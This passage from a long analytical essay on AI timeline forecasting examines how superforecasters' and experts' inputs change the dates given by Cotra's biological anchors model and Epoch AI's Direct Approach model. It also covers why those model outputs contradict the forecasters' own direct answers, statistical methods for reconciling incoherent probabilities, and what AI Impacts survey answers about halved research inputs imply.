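| Superforecasters', with Cotra's price halving time | 2063 |
| Superforecasters', with Cotra's starting cost of the largest run | 2066 |
| Superforecasters', with Cotra's starting price of compute | 2073 |
| Superforecasters', with Cotra's algorithmic rate | 2080 |
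| Superforecasters', with no ceiling on algorithms | 2052 |

The simplified version reproduces the delay of about forty years and Hadshar's finding that spending growth has the largest effect, followed among the growth rates by the price halving time. Changing the algorithmic rate makes no difference, because algorithms reach the ceiling decades before the target year at either rate, but removing the ceiling brings the date forward by 28 years.

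Hadshar's own robustness check fits this explanation. Cotra had assumed that algorithms improve more slowly for general tasks than for a narrow one like ImageNet, so the institute lengthened the superforecasters' halving times by a factor of 1.7, from 1.6 years to about 2.7. This hardly changed the outputs. The check mainly shows how tightly Cotra's ceilings limit algorithmic progress, so it is weak evidence that such progress is unimportant for AI timelines.

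That matters because Cotra's forecast was least accurate on algorithms. A 2025 comparison by John Crox, cited by Astral Codex Ten, puts algorithmic progress at 3.0x a year in Epoch AI's data, against the 1.3x that Cotra and a later modeller, Tom Davidson, had expected. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component. The superforecasters' 1.54x was somewhat closer, though it referred only to ImageNet. At 3.0x a year, algorithmic progress would reach the 3 OOM ceiling in just over six years, so correcting the rate without also reconsidering the ceiling would improve the forecast only for the near future.

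### What came out of the two models

The institute ran the biological anchors model with the superforecasters' medians and again with their most aggressive and most conservative values. It used superforecasters' and experts' answers separately in the Direct Approach model.

| Model and inputs | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, Cotra's inputs | 46% | | 78% | 2050 |
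| Biological anchors, superforecasters' medians | 20% | 35% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Biological anchors, most aggressive | 32% | | 71% | about 2065 |
| Biological anchors, most conservative | 7% | | 31% | after 2100 |
| Direct Approach, Epoch AI's defaults | 70% | 76% | 80% | 2036 |
| Direct Approach, superforecasters | 38% | 53% | 66% | 2065 |
| Direct Approach, experts | 49% | 65% | 74% | 2052 |

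Cotra's estimate of 2050 was her overall judgement in 2020, and she revised it to 2040 in 2022. The participants did not endorse any of the forecasts in the rows with survey inputs, and their own probabilities were far lower.

Hadshar gives some of the Direct Approach figures inconsistently. The summary tables have 53% and 65% for 2070, but a later passage has 35% and 46%. The summary figures, used above, are more credible because a recalculation restricted to people who also answered the final survey gave about 54% and 64%. Epoch AI's default range for algorithmic progress also appears as 0.21–0.65 OOM a year in one table and 0.35–0.75 in another. This is because Epoch AI replaced the higher range with the lower one on 31 July 2023, three weeks before the post came out, according to its changelog.

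The survey supplied only three inputs to Epoch AI's Direct Approach model: the baseline rate of algorithmic progress, current spending and growth in spending. The price forecasts went unused because the model already contains a hardware projection and lets the user adjust only the extra gains from specialised chips, which question 47 did not cover. The model's output therefore does not show what the forecasters' views on hardware imply.

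The same algorithmic forecast also had opposite effects in the two models. The median of 0.19 OOM a year is faster than Cotra's 0.09 to 0.15 but below Epoch AI's range. Hadshar found that spending growth again had the largest effect in the Direct Approach model, this time closely followed by algorithmic progress. Current spending hardly mattered, since $35 million and $60 million are close on a logarithmic scale.

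The experts' earlier date of 2052 comes from faster growth in both spending and algorithms, but only 14 to 19 experts answered the relevant questions. Five to seven of them specialized in AI, and about a third worked in other fields, such as nuclear weapons or climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall, so their record does not settle whether to prefer 2052 or 2065.

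The default median date used for comparison has also moved, from 2036 to 2029, since October 2023, when Epoch AI raised its assumptions about growth in spending and algorithms. Each Direct Approach date was an average of five runs of a random simulation. The institute discarded three of about fifty results as probable glitches because they were later than 2100. Epoch AI fixed two bugs in the simulation three days after the post appeared, so differences of a year or two between dates are not meaningful.

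### Why the extremes are not a 90% interval

Forecasters gave five percentiles for each question, from the 5th to the 95th. The institute combined the group's median 5th percentile for the price of compute with its median 95th percentiles for spending and algorithms in the most aggressive run of Cotra's model. It did the reverse in the most conservative run. Hadshar treats the range between the two outputs, for example 7% to 32% by 2050, as equivalent to a 90% confidence interval.

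Setting all three inputs to their 5th percentiles, then all three to their 95th, gives a range wider than a 90% interval, because the inputs rarely hit their extremes together. If they are independent, the chance that all three exceed their aggressive values is $0.05^3$, or 1 in 8,000. A less extreme input can make up for a more extreme one, so the relevant quantity is their sum on a logarithmic scale. If the three contribute equally to that sum and each is normally distributed on that scale, setting each to its 95th percentile puts the sum 2.85 standard deviations from its centre, whereas a 90% interval ends at 1.645. The range from one extreme to the other then covers 99.6% of the probability.

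If the inputs had been perfectly correlated, 90% would have been correct. But some XPT teams argued that cheaper compute and better algorithms would hold spending down, which would make the extreme combination even less likely than if the inputs were independent.

Other choices make the range too narrow. The institute paired percentiles across dates, comparing the 5th percentile for 2024 with the 5th for 2050, and the 95th with the 95th. For example, a forecaster might expect the largest run to cost 20 to 60 million dollars in 2024 and 100 million to 1.5 billion in 2050 (invented figures). Pairing low with low gives 5-fold growth, and high with high gives 25-fold. But if spending starts low and ends high, it grows 75-fold. The pairing leaves out this possibility. For the superforecasters, it produced a range of 6.4% to 11% for annual growth in spending, which is very narrow for a period of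 26 years. Taking the median of everyone's percentiles also narrows the range, because it hides disagreement between forecasters.

The ceilings and the requirement distribution also stayed the same throughout. Cotra entered hardware prices, algorithms and spending as single numbers, and *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that the output therefore leaves out uncertainty about these guesses. So the range may be too wide for the reason in the previous paragraphs and too narrow for these reasons, and the published numbers don't show which error is larger. A proper interval would require drawing many combinations of inputs from a joint distribution and running the model on each. Epoch AI's simulation does something similar, but draws each input independently.

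### Where questions and inputs did not match

None of the three questions exactly matched the models' inputs. Question 47 specified a chip's retail price at release, while Cotra's figure allowed for large buyers, who she thought pay two to three times less. This difference explains a good part of the initial 5.4-fold gap. She also expected a one-time gain, not covered by the question, of about sixfold from chips designed for machine learning, through more localised memory and shorter number formats. Her faster price decline after that depends on new technologies such as optical computing. She called her hardware forecasts the ones most likely to be knowably mistaken.

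The quality of the answers was another problem. One XPT team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article, and some predicted future prices higher than chips had already reached. Hadshar notes that by 2023 an Epoch AI estimate of operations per dollar was already outside the superforecasters' range, and that Cotra's figure was bound to prove more accurate. The Direct Approach model uses only $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations per dollar for 2023, less than either of them. Estimates of the *present* price can evidently differ by a factor of ten, depending on the chips, number formats and working lives assumed.

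Question 48 used progress on one image benchmark as a proxy for progress towards transformative AI. Both models allow for a correction. Cotra lengthened the halving times measured on narrow tasks, and Epoch AI multiplies the rate of progress in computer vision by a factor with a median of about two-thirds. The institute did not adjust the superforecasters' rate in its main run of Cotra's model because she did not explicitly state her correction method.

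The rate also came from a forecast for 2024 to 2030, but the institute applied it until 2100. Without a ceiling, a halving every 1.6 years for 75 years would cut the requirement by 14 OOM. Forecasters who expected progress on ImageNet to slow after 2030 had no way to say so. The ceilings prevented an absurd result, but they are Cotra's assumptions, and no forecaster was asked about them.

The XPT didn't ask about the requirement itself, and this is the largest gap. Hadshar's personal follow-up, *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, calls the requirement a very important driver of the outputs. In the medium-horizon calculation, raising it tenfold delays the date by about nine years with the superforecasters' inputs and by four with Cotra's. With requirements at the low end of Cotra's distribution, even the superforecasters' slow growth is consistent with very short timelines.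 The 2090 date therefore combines the superforecasters' views on growth with Cotra's view on the requirement, and there is no evidence that anyone holds both.

### A $300 million training run in 2050

Spending matters most to the result, and the spending forecast now looks too low. It puts the largest training run at $35 million in 2024, with the cost doubling every 8.4 years, which gives only about $300 million in 2050. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of 2023 cost $61 million. Hadshar points out that if OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in August 2022, as another Epoch AI estimate suggests, then the forecast for 2024 was already too low when the tournament closed in October 2022.

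If spending starts at $61 million in 2023, it reaches $300 million in 2028 with growth of 34% a year and in 2025 with growth of 91%, the two ends of Epoch AI's default range at the time of the exercise. With Epoch's revised range of 146% to 246% a year, spending reaches that level in 2024. These dates are extrapolated from an estimate for 2023, not observed costs, but all of them are more than twenty years before the superforecasters' median.

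A comparison in operations is even less favourable. With the superforecasters' price decline, the largest run of 2050 would use about $1.7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* judged that runs of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, over ten times larger, would likely be possible by 2030, with electric power as the first constraint. That estimate concerns technical feasibility, not whether anyone will pay for such a run. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* tries to predict what developers will use, and its central estimate for 2030 is $4.7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, which is also above the superforecasters' figure for 2050.

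The superforecasters' starting point was much better than their growth rate. Their forecasts implied a largest run of about $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2024, while *Projecting compute trends* expected $8 \times 10^{25}$ for 2025. Cotra's inputs gave $3.8 \times 10^{27}$, almost fifty times that projection, though she had already come to think a billion-dollar run by 2025 less likely after technology shares fell in 2022. The superforecasters did worse on growth. The comparison that Astral Codex Ten cites puts recent growth in the physical compute of frontier training runs at 3.6x a year. At that pace, the 700-fold increase that the superforecasters' medians imply for 2024 to 2050 would take about five years.

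The rationales show why the forecasts differed. Many XPT forecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Some noted that the most expensive runs had cost around $10 million for several years, that Meta and Google were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would keep language models small. Cotra instead started from what a company could afford if it believed a transformative system was within reach. The largest firms had $50–100 billion in cash and could borrow perhaps $100–500 billion more, and the final training run might be a tenth to a half of a project's total cost. From this she estimated spending of about $100 billion on a single run in 2040, which implies that spending doubles roughly every two years from 2025.

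Her method assumes that developers have reason to expect a transformative result, a condition that question 46 left out. A forecaster who thinks transformative AI unlikely this century will sensibly predict modest spending, and using that prediction in the model moves its date for transformative AI later. A planner could avoid this circularity by asking for two spending forecasts, one assuming that AI systems already earn large profits and one assuming that they don't.

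## When the model contradicts the experts' own forecasts

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives transformative AI a probability of about 35% by 2070, and Epoch AI's model gives 53%. When a survey at the end of the tournament asked the superforecasters directly about 2070, their median answer was 3.75%. With the experts' inputs, Epoch AI's model gives 65%, while the experts' median direct answer was 16%. Epoch AI's model gave almost the same results with inputs only from people who also took the final survey, so differences in who answered do not explain the gap.

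When the models contradict the forecasters' direct forecasts, the forecasters may reject the models' step from compute to transformative AI, their estimates of the models' inputs may be wrong, or their direct forecasts may be wrong. More than one of these may be true.

### Compute, AGI and growth

The models and the survey conflict partly because they concern different events. The models estimate when enough compute will be available, whereas the survey question was about annual growth above 15%. The survey also covered an event in between, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation.

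| By 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Enough compute, Cotra's model | 35% | |
| Enough compute, Epoch AI's model | 53% | 65% |
| AGI, direct forecast | 13% | 25% |
| Growth above 15%, direct forecast | 3.75% | 16% |

This comparison assumes that AGI can't arrive before the compute does, and that growth above 15% can't happen without AGI. The superforecasters' direct forecasts are then consistent with Cotra's model if they give AGI a 37% chance once the compute exists, and such growth a 29% chance once AGI exists, since 35% × 37% × 29% is about 3.75%. With Epoch AI's model, the 37% falls to 25%. The experts' corresponding probabilities are 38% and 64%, so the two groups seem to disagree more about what AGI would do to the economy than about whether enough compute would produce it.

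These are ratios of group medians, so they only roughly indicate what any one person believed, but none of them is absurd. Somebody might think that compute is useless without the right data, or that regulation and slow construction would hold growth below 15% even if machines could do every job. Judging by what the forecasters wrote during the tournament, Hadshar thinks they would probably have rejected the assumptions of Cotra's model. Hadshar also quotes a warning from Epoch AI's modellers that their model's outputs are not their all-things-considered views. The tournament didn't ask for either conditional probability, so the forecasters may have believed what these ratios imply, or they may have answered each question without thinking about the others.

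### Better inputs would widen the gap

Correcting the errors in the superforecasters' inputs widens the gap between the models' results and the direct forecasts. The superforecasters expected too little spending and too high a price for compute, so more accurate numbers would make the models' dates earlier. Epoch AI's default inputs gave a 76% probability by 2070. Even the superforecasters' most conservative inputs gave 7% by 2050 in Cotra's model, almost twice their direct forecast for 2070.

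A larger compute requirement could close the gap, but the increase would have to be enormous. With the superforecasters' medians, Cotra's model gives about 3% by 2030. For it to give 3% by 2070 instead, the whole distribution of requirements would have to rise by as much as effective compute grows in those forty years. Using the medium-horizon ceiling, that is roughly a little over six orders of magnitude, with about four from hardware and spending and two from the algorithmic savings still available after 2030. The medium-horizon median would rise from $3 \times 10^{34}$ to nearly $10^{41}$ FLOP, the median of the evolution anchor. A forecaster who accepted everything else in the model would therefore have to believe that training a transformative system typically takes about as much computation as all of animal evolution. It seems more likely that the forecasters doubted the model's structure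 or never considered its compute requirement.

### How far the direct answers depend on the question

The direct forecasts are not a solid standard for judging the models either. As described earlier, both groups contradicted themselves by giving growth above 15% a lower probability by 2100 than by 2070. For the experts, the contradiction depends on which 2100 forecast an analyst uses. The main tournament and the final survey both asked for one, and among experts who answered both times, the median fell from 16.9% to 10%. Only the first is consistent with their 16% by 2070. The superforecasters' medians for 2100 were 2.75% and 3%, and both contradict their 2070 forecast.

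Their answers about AGI varied more. About 26% of superforecasters gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2070, but about 38% agreed with a statement that it would arrive by the end of 2072. Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can hardly explain differences that large.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report even larger effects from the 2023 AI Impacts survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. It gave the same chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second event should come no later than the first, but the forecast put it 69 years later. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

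Several differences between the questions might have contributed. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations followed others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some respondents may have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about feasibility.

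The format of the question also affects the forecasts. A random half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. Since the split was random, the format must have caused most of this difference. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so their headline date of 2047 gives both equal weight.

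The tournament question that produced the 3.75% figure named a year and asked for a probability, the format that led to later dates in the AI Impacts survey. The superforecasters might have given earlier dates if the question had named a probability and asked for a year, though nobody has tested this on them.

Reporting errors can add to the confusion. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute has since corrected the misreported panel answers described earlier and now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

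Grace and colleagues also built a very simple model from their respondents' answers. They asked each respondent how much of the progress needed for human-level performance in their area had occurred since they started working in it, then extrapolated that pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct question about tasks and far from the 93 years from the one about occupations. The model therefore agrees with the direct forecasts only if one uses the question about tasks, even though the two questions are nearly equivalent. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods, Grace writes that trustworthy quantitative models are better than guesses where they exist, and sees little reason to think the survey's forecasts are highly reliable.

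### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some of the tournament's forecasts about AI have now resolved, and most of those forecasts were too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the results that AI systems actually reached:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
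| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

This is the best evidence that the direct forecasts of transformative AI are too low, especially the superforecasters', but it is limited. All four results came from the same few years of progress in language models, so they amount to fewer than four independent tests, and a high score in mathematics falls far short of 15% growth. Across all 38 resolved questions, most of which were not about AI, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between a person's accuracy and their views on long-term risks. A planner therefore can't just adopt the most accurate forecasters' views about 2070.

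Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not clearly beat the trend rule. The institute notes that many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules are hard to beat on both. The result may therefore favour the models, which extend trends in compute, less than it first appears to.

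A group that followed AI more closely forecast benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly readers of AI Digest, which ran the survey. They were not a random sample, as half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
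| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters' largest underestimate was of revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But many expected revenue to grow two- or threefold, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct start, and it actually grew almost fivefold. This error matters because the dates in both models depend heavily on spending. These forecasters and the tournament's superforecasters are very different groups, yet they erred in the same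 direction on closely related quantities.

People who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 did about as well on short-run forecasts as those who expected it later, so short-run accuracy did not show which long-run view was right. Epoch AI points out that someone can predict rapid progress on benchmarks and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks have little to do with the ability to replace human work.

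Overall, the record justifies raising the superforecasters' 3.75%, but it doesn't show by how much, and it doesn't particularly support 35% or 53%. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Repairing contradictory answers

Statisticians have developed methods for making contradictory probabilities coherent. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compare the problem to surveying. Measured angles and distances never fit together exactly, so a surveyor looks for the consistent set of values that best matches the measurements. They point out that the problem is formally the same whether two conflicting estimates come from two people or from one person using two methods, such as intuition and an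 economic model. The tournament's direct forecasts and its model outputs conflict in this way.

Their *internal* approach assumes that a person has coherent probabilities in mind but states them with some error. In the simplest version, one looks for the coherent values with the smallest total squared distance from the stated ones, and gives more weight to the more reliable answers. In one of their examples, a man puts his chance of dying from cancer at 35%. He also gives himself a 40% chance of getting cancer and, if he does, a 70% chance of dying from it, which implies 28%. If $d$ is the direct answer and $a$ and $b$ are the two parts, the reconciled value is approximately

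$$\hat{p} = \frac{d + ab/v}{1 + 1/v}, \qquad v = a^2 + b^2$$

Here $v$ is the variance of the product divided by the variance of a single answer, assuming all the answers have independent errors of equal size. With these numbers $v$ is 0.65, so the product gets somewhat more weight than the direct answer, and the result is 31%.

The same formula can combine the superforecasters' 3.75% with Cotra's model, but it also needs their probability of growth above 15% once the compute is available. Suppose they had put this at 30% (an invented figure). Then the model implies 35% × 30%, or 10.5%, and the formula gives 9.3%. The result is close to the model's figure because $v$ is only 0.21, which depends on the assumption that a forecaster is as likely to be ten percentage points off at 4% as at 35%. Lindley and colleagues recommend using log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$) when probabilities are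 small. On that scale the same calculation gives about 6%, and the forecasters' statements don't determine which scale is right.

Reconciliation can also produce coherent but implausible results. The experts gave a 16% chance of growth above 15% by 2070, but only a 10% chance by 2100. The nearest coherent pair is 13% for both dates. This implies no chance that such growth first occurs between 2070 and 2100, which is surely not what the experts meant.

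Other methods extend this idea to whole sets of answers. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students to estimate the chances of simple and complex weather events, then looked for the coherent probabilities nearest to each student's answers. None of the students gave coherent estimates, but their estimates had close coherent approximations. In *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, Osherson and Vardi (2006) address the same problem for a panel whose members judge different but overlapping events.

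When several experts give probabilities that don't add up to 100%, their combined forecast can depend on how one corrects the probabilities and whether one does so before or after averaging. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines two flu specialists. Amira gives a 50% chance that the next pandemic will come in a certain year and a 10% chance that it won't. Benito gives 20% and 60%. Adding equal amounts to both of a person's answers until they total 100% gives Amira 70% and Benito 30% for a pandemic that year, which average to 50%. Scaling each person's answers up in proportion gives 83% and 25%, which average to 54%. Averaging the original answers first and then scaling gives 50%.

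One could also give more weight to people whose answers need less correction. Benito's answers moved by ten points each and Amira's by twenty, so he might get twice her weight, which lowers the first average to 43%. But coherence is at best a sign of care. A forecaster who gave transformative AI a 0.1% chance by 2070 and 0.2% by 2100 would need no correction and would get more weight than the tournament's experts, regardless of whether those forecasts were accurate.

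Missing answers are another problem. Fewer than half of the tournament's superforecasters answered any given question relevant to Cotra's model, and *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* notes that simple averaging requires every expert to answer every question. Combining forecasts is even harder for a planner with one expert on chips and another on algorithms, because the two experts may have no question in common. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, examines four ways of combining such experts and argues that none of them works.

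None of these repairs uses facts about AI. The *external* approach of Lindley and colleagues can use them, because it treats the expert's answer as evidence. An observer starts with their own probability, then updates it by comparing how likely the expert would be to give that answer if the event were going to happen and if it were not. In one worked example, the observer hears 67% from a fairly good forecaster and ends up at 75%. A planner could apply this approach to the superforecasters' 3.75% to account for how much they underestimated AI progress. But the planner would need to know how often such forecasters give 3.75% to events that occur decades later, and no such record exists.

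### When splitting a question helps

A model of AI development splits one hard question into several that look easier. According to Lindley and colleagues, this can make the estimate more precise by providing a second estimate to combine with the direct one. In their example, someone puts the chance of an energy crisis at 70% directly and at 65% by way of another event, whose probability is known to be 50%. Reconciling the two gives 67%, with three times the precision (the inverse of the variance) of the direct estimate.

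The gain depends on the errors being independent. If the errors in the three assessments have a correlation of 0.5, the reconciled figure is still 67%, but precision rises by only 50%. Errors in AI forecasts seem likely to be correlated. The superforecasters were too pessimistic about both spending and the price of compute, and these errors compound when the two are multiplied. Not knowing the probability of the intermediate event also reduces the gain, especially when the outcome depends heavily on that event, as transformative AI presumably does on compute.

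Splitting a question into parts is therefore most useful when the same people answer every part and the whole question. A survey could ask each forecaster for the chance that a training run of a given size happens by 2050, the chance of AGI by 2070 if it does and if it doesn't, and the chance of AGI by 2070 overall. It could then show them the overall chance implied by their other answers and let them change whichever answer they trust least. Lindley and colleagues accept that people can often resolve their own contradictions this way, but prefer an explicit model because it shows what information is needed to reconcile the answers. The tournament didn't give its forecasters a chance to compare and revise their answers like this.

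## What answers about halved inputs imply when taken together

Besides milestone dates, the AI Impacts surveys collected researchers' views on how much each input to AI research had mattered. Respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made if the past decade had supplied half as much of one input. The answers are too large for a modeller to use as weights for hardware and algorithms, because they would then imply that halving both inputs would have eliminated all progress.

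### The question and its answers

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave each respondent three of the question's five parts at random. In four of the parts, respondents imagined that the past decade had seen half as much researcher effort, work on training datasets, funding or progress in algorithms. For algorithms, AI Impacts suggested imagining that conceptual insights had come half as often. For hardware, it told respondents that the cost of computing had fallen 20-fold in ten years and asked them to imagine a 5-fold fall instead, "around half as far on a log scale". AI Impacts repeated the question in 2022.

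| Input reduced | Respondents in 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | 71 | 30% | 25% |
| Fall in hardware cost | 64 | 50% | 60% |
| Training data | 71 | 40% | 50% |
| Funding | 68 | 40% | 35% |
| Algorithmic progress | 59 | 50% | 50% |

In the 2023 survey, hardware again had the largest estimated effect, but algorithmic progress dropped to the bottom along with researcher effort. Grace and colleagues take the fairly even estimates across inputs as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of AI progress. Individual answers varied widely. Many more people than expected answered 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some misunderstood the question.

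AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the analysis covers 1,580 respondents and probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts recruits. That would matter for a question about inputs, because those researchers have direct experience of the largest training runs. Portfolio's article focuses on milestone dates and risks, so this section tests the 2016 and 2022 medians.

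### Why the two losses should add up to half at most

The simplest model treats progress as a weighted sum of hardware and algorithmic gains, both in logarithms. Let $h$ be the hardware gain as a fraction of what the decade actually delivered, and $a$ the same for algorithms, so that both were 1 in reality. Then

$$P = w_h h + w_a a + \text{other inputs}, \qquad w_h + w_a \le 1$$

where $P$ is progress, also 1 in reality, and each weight is the share of progress that an input accounts for. If hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold, $h$ drops to $\log 5 / \log 20 = 0.54$, so progress drops by $0.46\,w_h$. Halving algorithmic progress costs $0.5\,w_a$. Since the weights add up to 1 at most, the two losses add up to 50% at most.

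The medians add up to 100% in 2016 and 110% in 2022, above the limit of 50%. Solving for the 2016 weights gives 1.08 for hardware and 1.00 for algorithms, so each input would account for all of the decade's progress by itself. Adding training data increases the excess, because the three medians add up to 140% and the limit is still 50%. Funding and researcher effort don't belong in the sum, since they are used to buy hardware, collect data and find algorithms.

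Measuring hardware on a different scale does not fix the model. The 2016 question included an example in which progress is proportional to the computation a dollar buys, so the slower fall in cost means 75% less progress. On that scale, the limit rises to 75%, still well below 100%.

The hardware answer is also far from what measured growth rates imply. The rates quoted earlier were 1.3x a year for hardware and 3x for algorithms, so hardware supplies 19% of the combined gain. At those rates, the slower fall in hardware cost would reduce overall progress by about 9%, and halving algorithmic progress would reduce it by about 40%. Either the respondents thought that cheap hardware contributes much more to progress than its share of effective compute suggests, or they were answering a different question.

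### Hardware that works through algorithms

The first repair assumes that cheaper hardware matters only because it helps researchers find better algorithms, for instance by letting them run more experiments. Halving algorithmic progress costs half of all progress, so $w_a$ has to be 1 and $w_h$ has to be 0. The slower fall in hardware cost also costs half of all progress, and with no direct effect it must do so by halving algorithmic gains:

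$$P = a, \qquad a = 1 - 1.08\,(1 - h)$$

The coefficient is 0.5 divided by 0.46, so algorithmic gains change by 1.08 units for each unit of hardware gain, where a unit is the whole decade's gain in that input. In orders of magnitude (OOM), the ratio depends on how one measures algorithmic progress. The 20-fold fall in hardware cost is 1.3 OOM. If algorithms gained 4.5 OOM over the same ten years, as the 2.8x a year of Ho and colleagues (2024) implies, then by this coefficient each tenfold fall in hardware cost led to about 3.7 OOM of algorithmic gains. With the 1.7x a year measured on AlexNet, it led to 1.9 OOM.

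This model fits the 2016 medians exactly, but it implies that algorithms would hardly improve without cheaper hardware. With $h = 0$, the formula gives $a = -0.08$, which is roughly zero. The 2022 medians raise the coefficient to 1.30, which implies that a decade without hardware progress would have set algorithms back by 30% of a decade's gains. Researchers don't forget methods on that scale, so a modeller would have to replace the straight line with a curve. The curve $a = h^{1.5}$ fits the 2022 answers and reaches zero when hardware stands still.

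The same reasoning extends to the answer about researchers. If halving the number of researchers would have reduced progress by 30%, and they too contribute only through algorithms, then algorithmic progress grew roughly with the square root of their number.

### Perfect complements

The second repair drops the sum. Two inputs are perfect complements if progress depends entirely on whichever is scarcer, as with left and right shoes:

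$$P = \min(h, a)$$

If hardware and algorithms were in balance over the past decade, a shortfall in either one reduces progress by the same proportion. The model predicts a loss of 46% for hardware and 50% for algorithms. Allowing for people's tendency to answer in round numbers, the 2016 medians fit almost perfectly. No loss is counted twice, because halving both inputs together still reduces progress by only half.

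The 2022 hardware median of 60% fits less well, because progress can't fall by more than the scarcer input does. The assumption of balance is also demanding, because if algorithms had been even slightly scarcer than hardware, a small slowdown in hardware would have made no difference. In formulas with partial substitution, which the next section covers, even a small slowdown in hardware reduces progress.

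### Misread questions

The third repair keeps the weighted sum but drops the assumption that the answers are accurate. The many answers of 100% are hard to explain as considered opinions, since they mean that AI would have made no progress in a decade with half as many researchers or half as much funding. Some of these respondents may have estimated how much longer the same progress would take, since progress at half speed takes 100% longer. An answer of 0% is more ambiguous, because it may be a mistake or the right answer for someone who thinks the input didn't matter.

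These extreme answers cannot account for medians of 50% by themselves. Suppose that people's real views centre on 24%, with a standard deviation of 25 points, and that a further group who misread the question makes up 15% of the sample and answers 100%. The median then rises only to about 30%, and mistaken zeros would pull it back down. (All these figures are invented.)

A subtler misreading would have to affect respondents in the middle of the distribution. The question about algorithms uses the word "progress" for both the input and the outcome, so respondents can easily read "half as much progress in AI algorithms" as "half as much progress". The part about researchers gave 50 as its first example answer, for anyone who thinks progress is proportional to the number of researchers. A respondent who considers each input in isolation and answers in proportion will write 50 every time. Someone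 who believes the inputs are perfect complements would give almost the same answers, so we can't tell from the medians whether respondents had thought about it and held that belief or just halved each answer out of habit.

If the answers are about twice as large as they should be, a modeller can scale down the weights of 1.08 and 1.00 until they add up to 1. The weights are then 0.52 for hardware and 0.48 for algorithms, and the predicted loss from either change is 24%. This scaling restores coherence, but nothing in the survey supports choosing an even split rather than the 19% share for hardware that the measured rates imply.

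### If hardware stops improving

The models give nearly the same estimate of what AI progress would have been over the past decade with slower hardware progress, except for the third, which is inconsistent with the answers. They give different estimates for a future decade in which hardware doesn't improve at all. The table shows progress as a percentage of the past decade's actual progress.

| Model | Hardware stops | Hardware stops, algorithms gain as much as before | Algorithms stop, hardware continues |
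|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware works only through algorithms | about 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Perfect complements | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted sum, answers shrunk to fit | 48% | 48% | 52% |

The middle column describes a world in which researchers keep up their pace despite the hardware stall, perhaps because they pay for larger experiments or learn to do with fewer. In that world, the stall does not slow AI progress if hardware matters only as a research tool, but if hardware and algorithms are perfect complements, better algorithms accumulate unused until hardware improves again. A planner choosing between support for chip development and support for algorithmic research would therefore reach opposite decisions under the two models, although both reproduce the 2016 medians.

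The weighted sum predicts a smaller slowdown, whose size depends entirely on the weights. If hardware's share is 19%, AI progress would continue at 81% of its former pace after hardware progress stalled completely. The survey is therefore consistent with a hardware stall causing anything from a mild slowdown to a full stop.

### Separate groups and undefined progress

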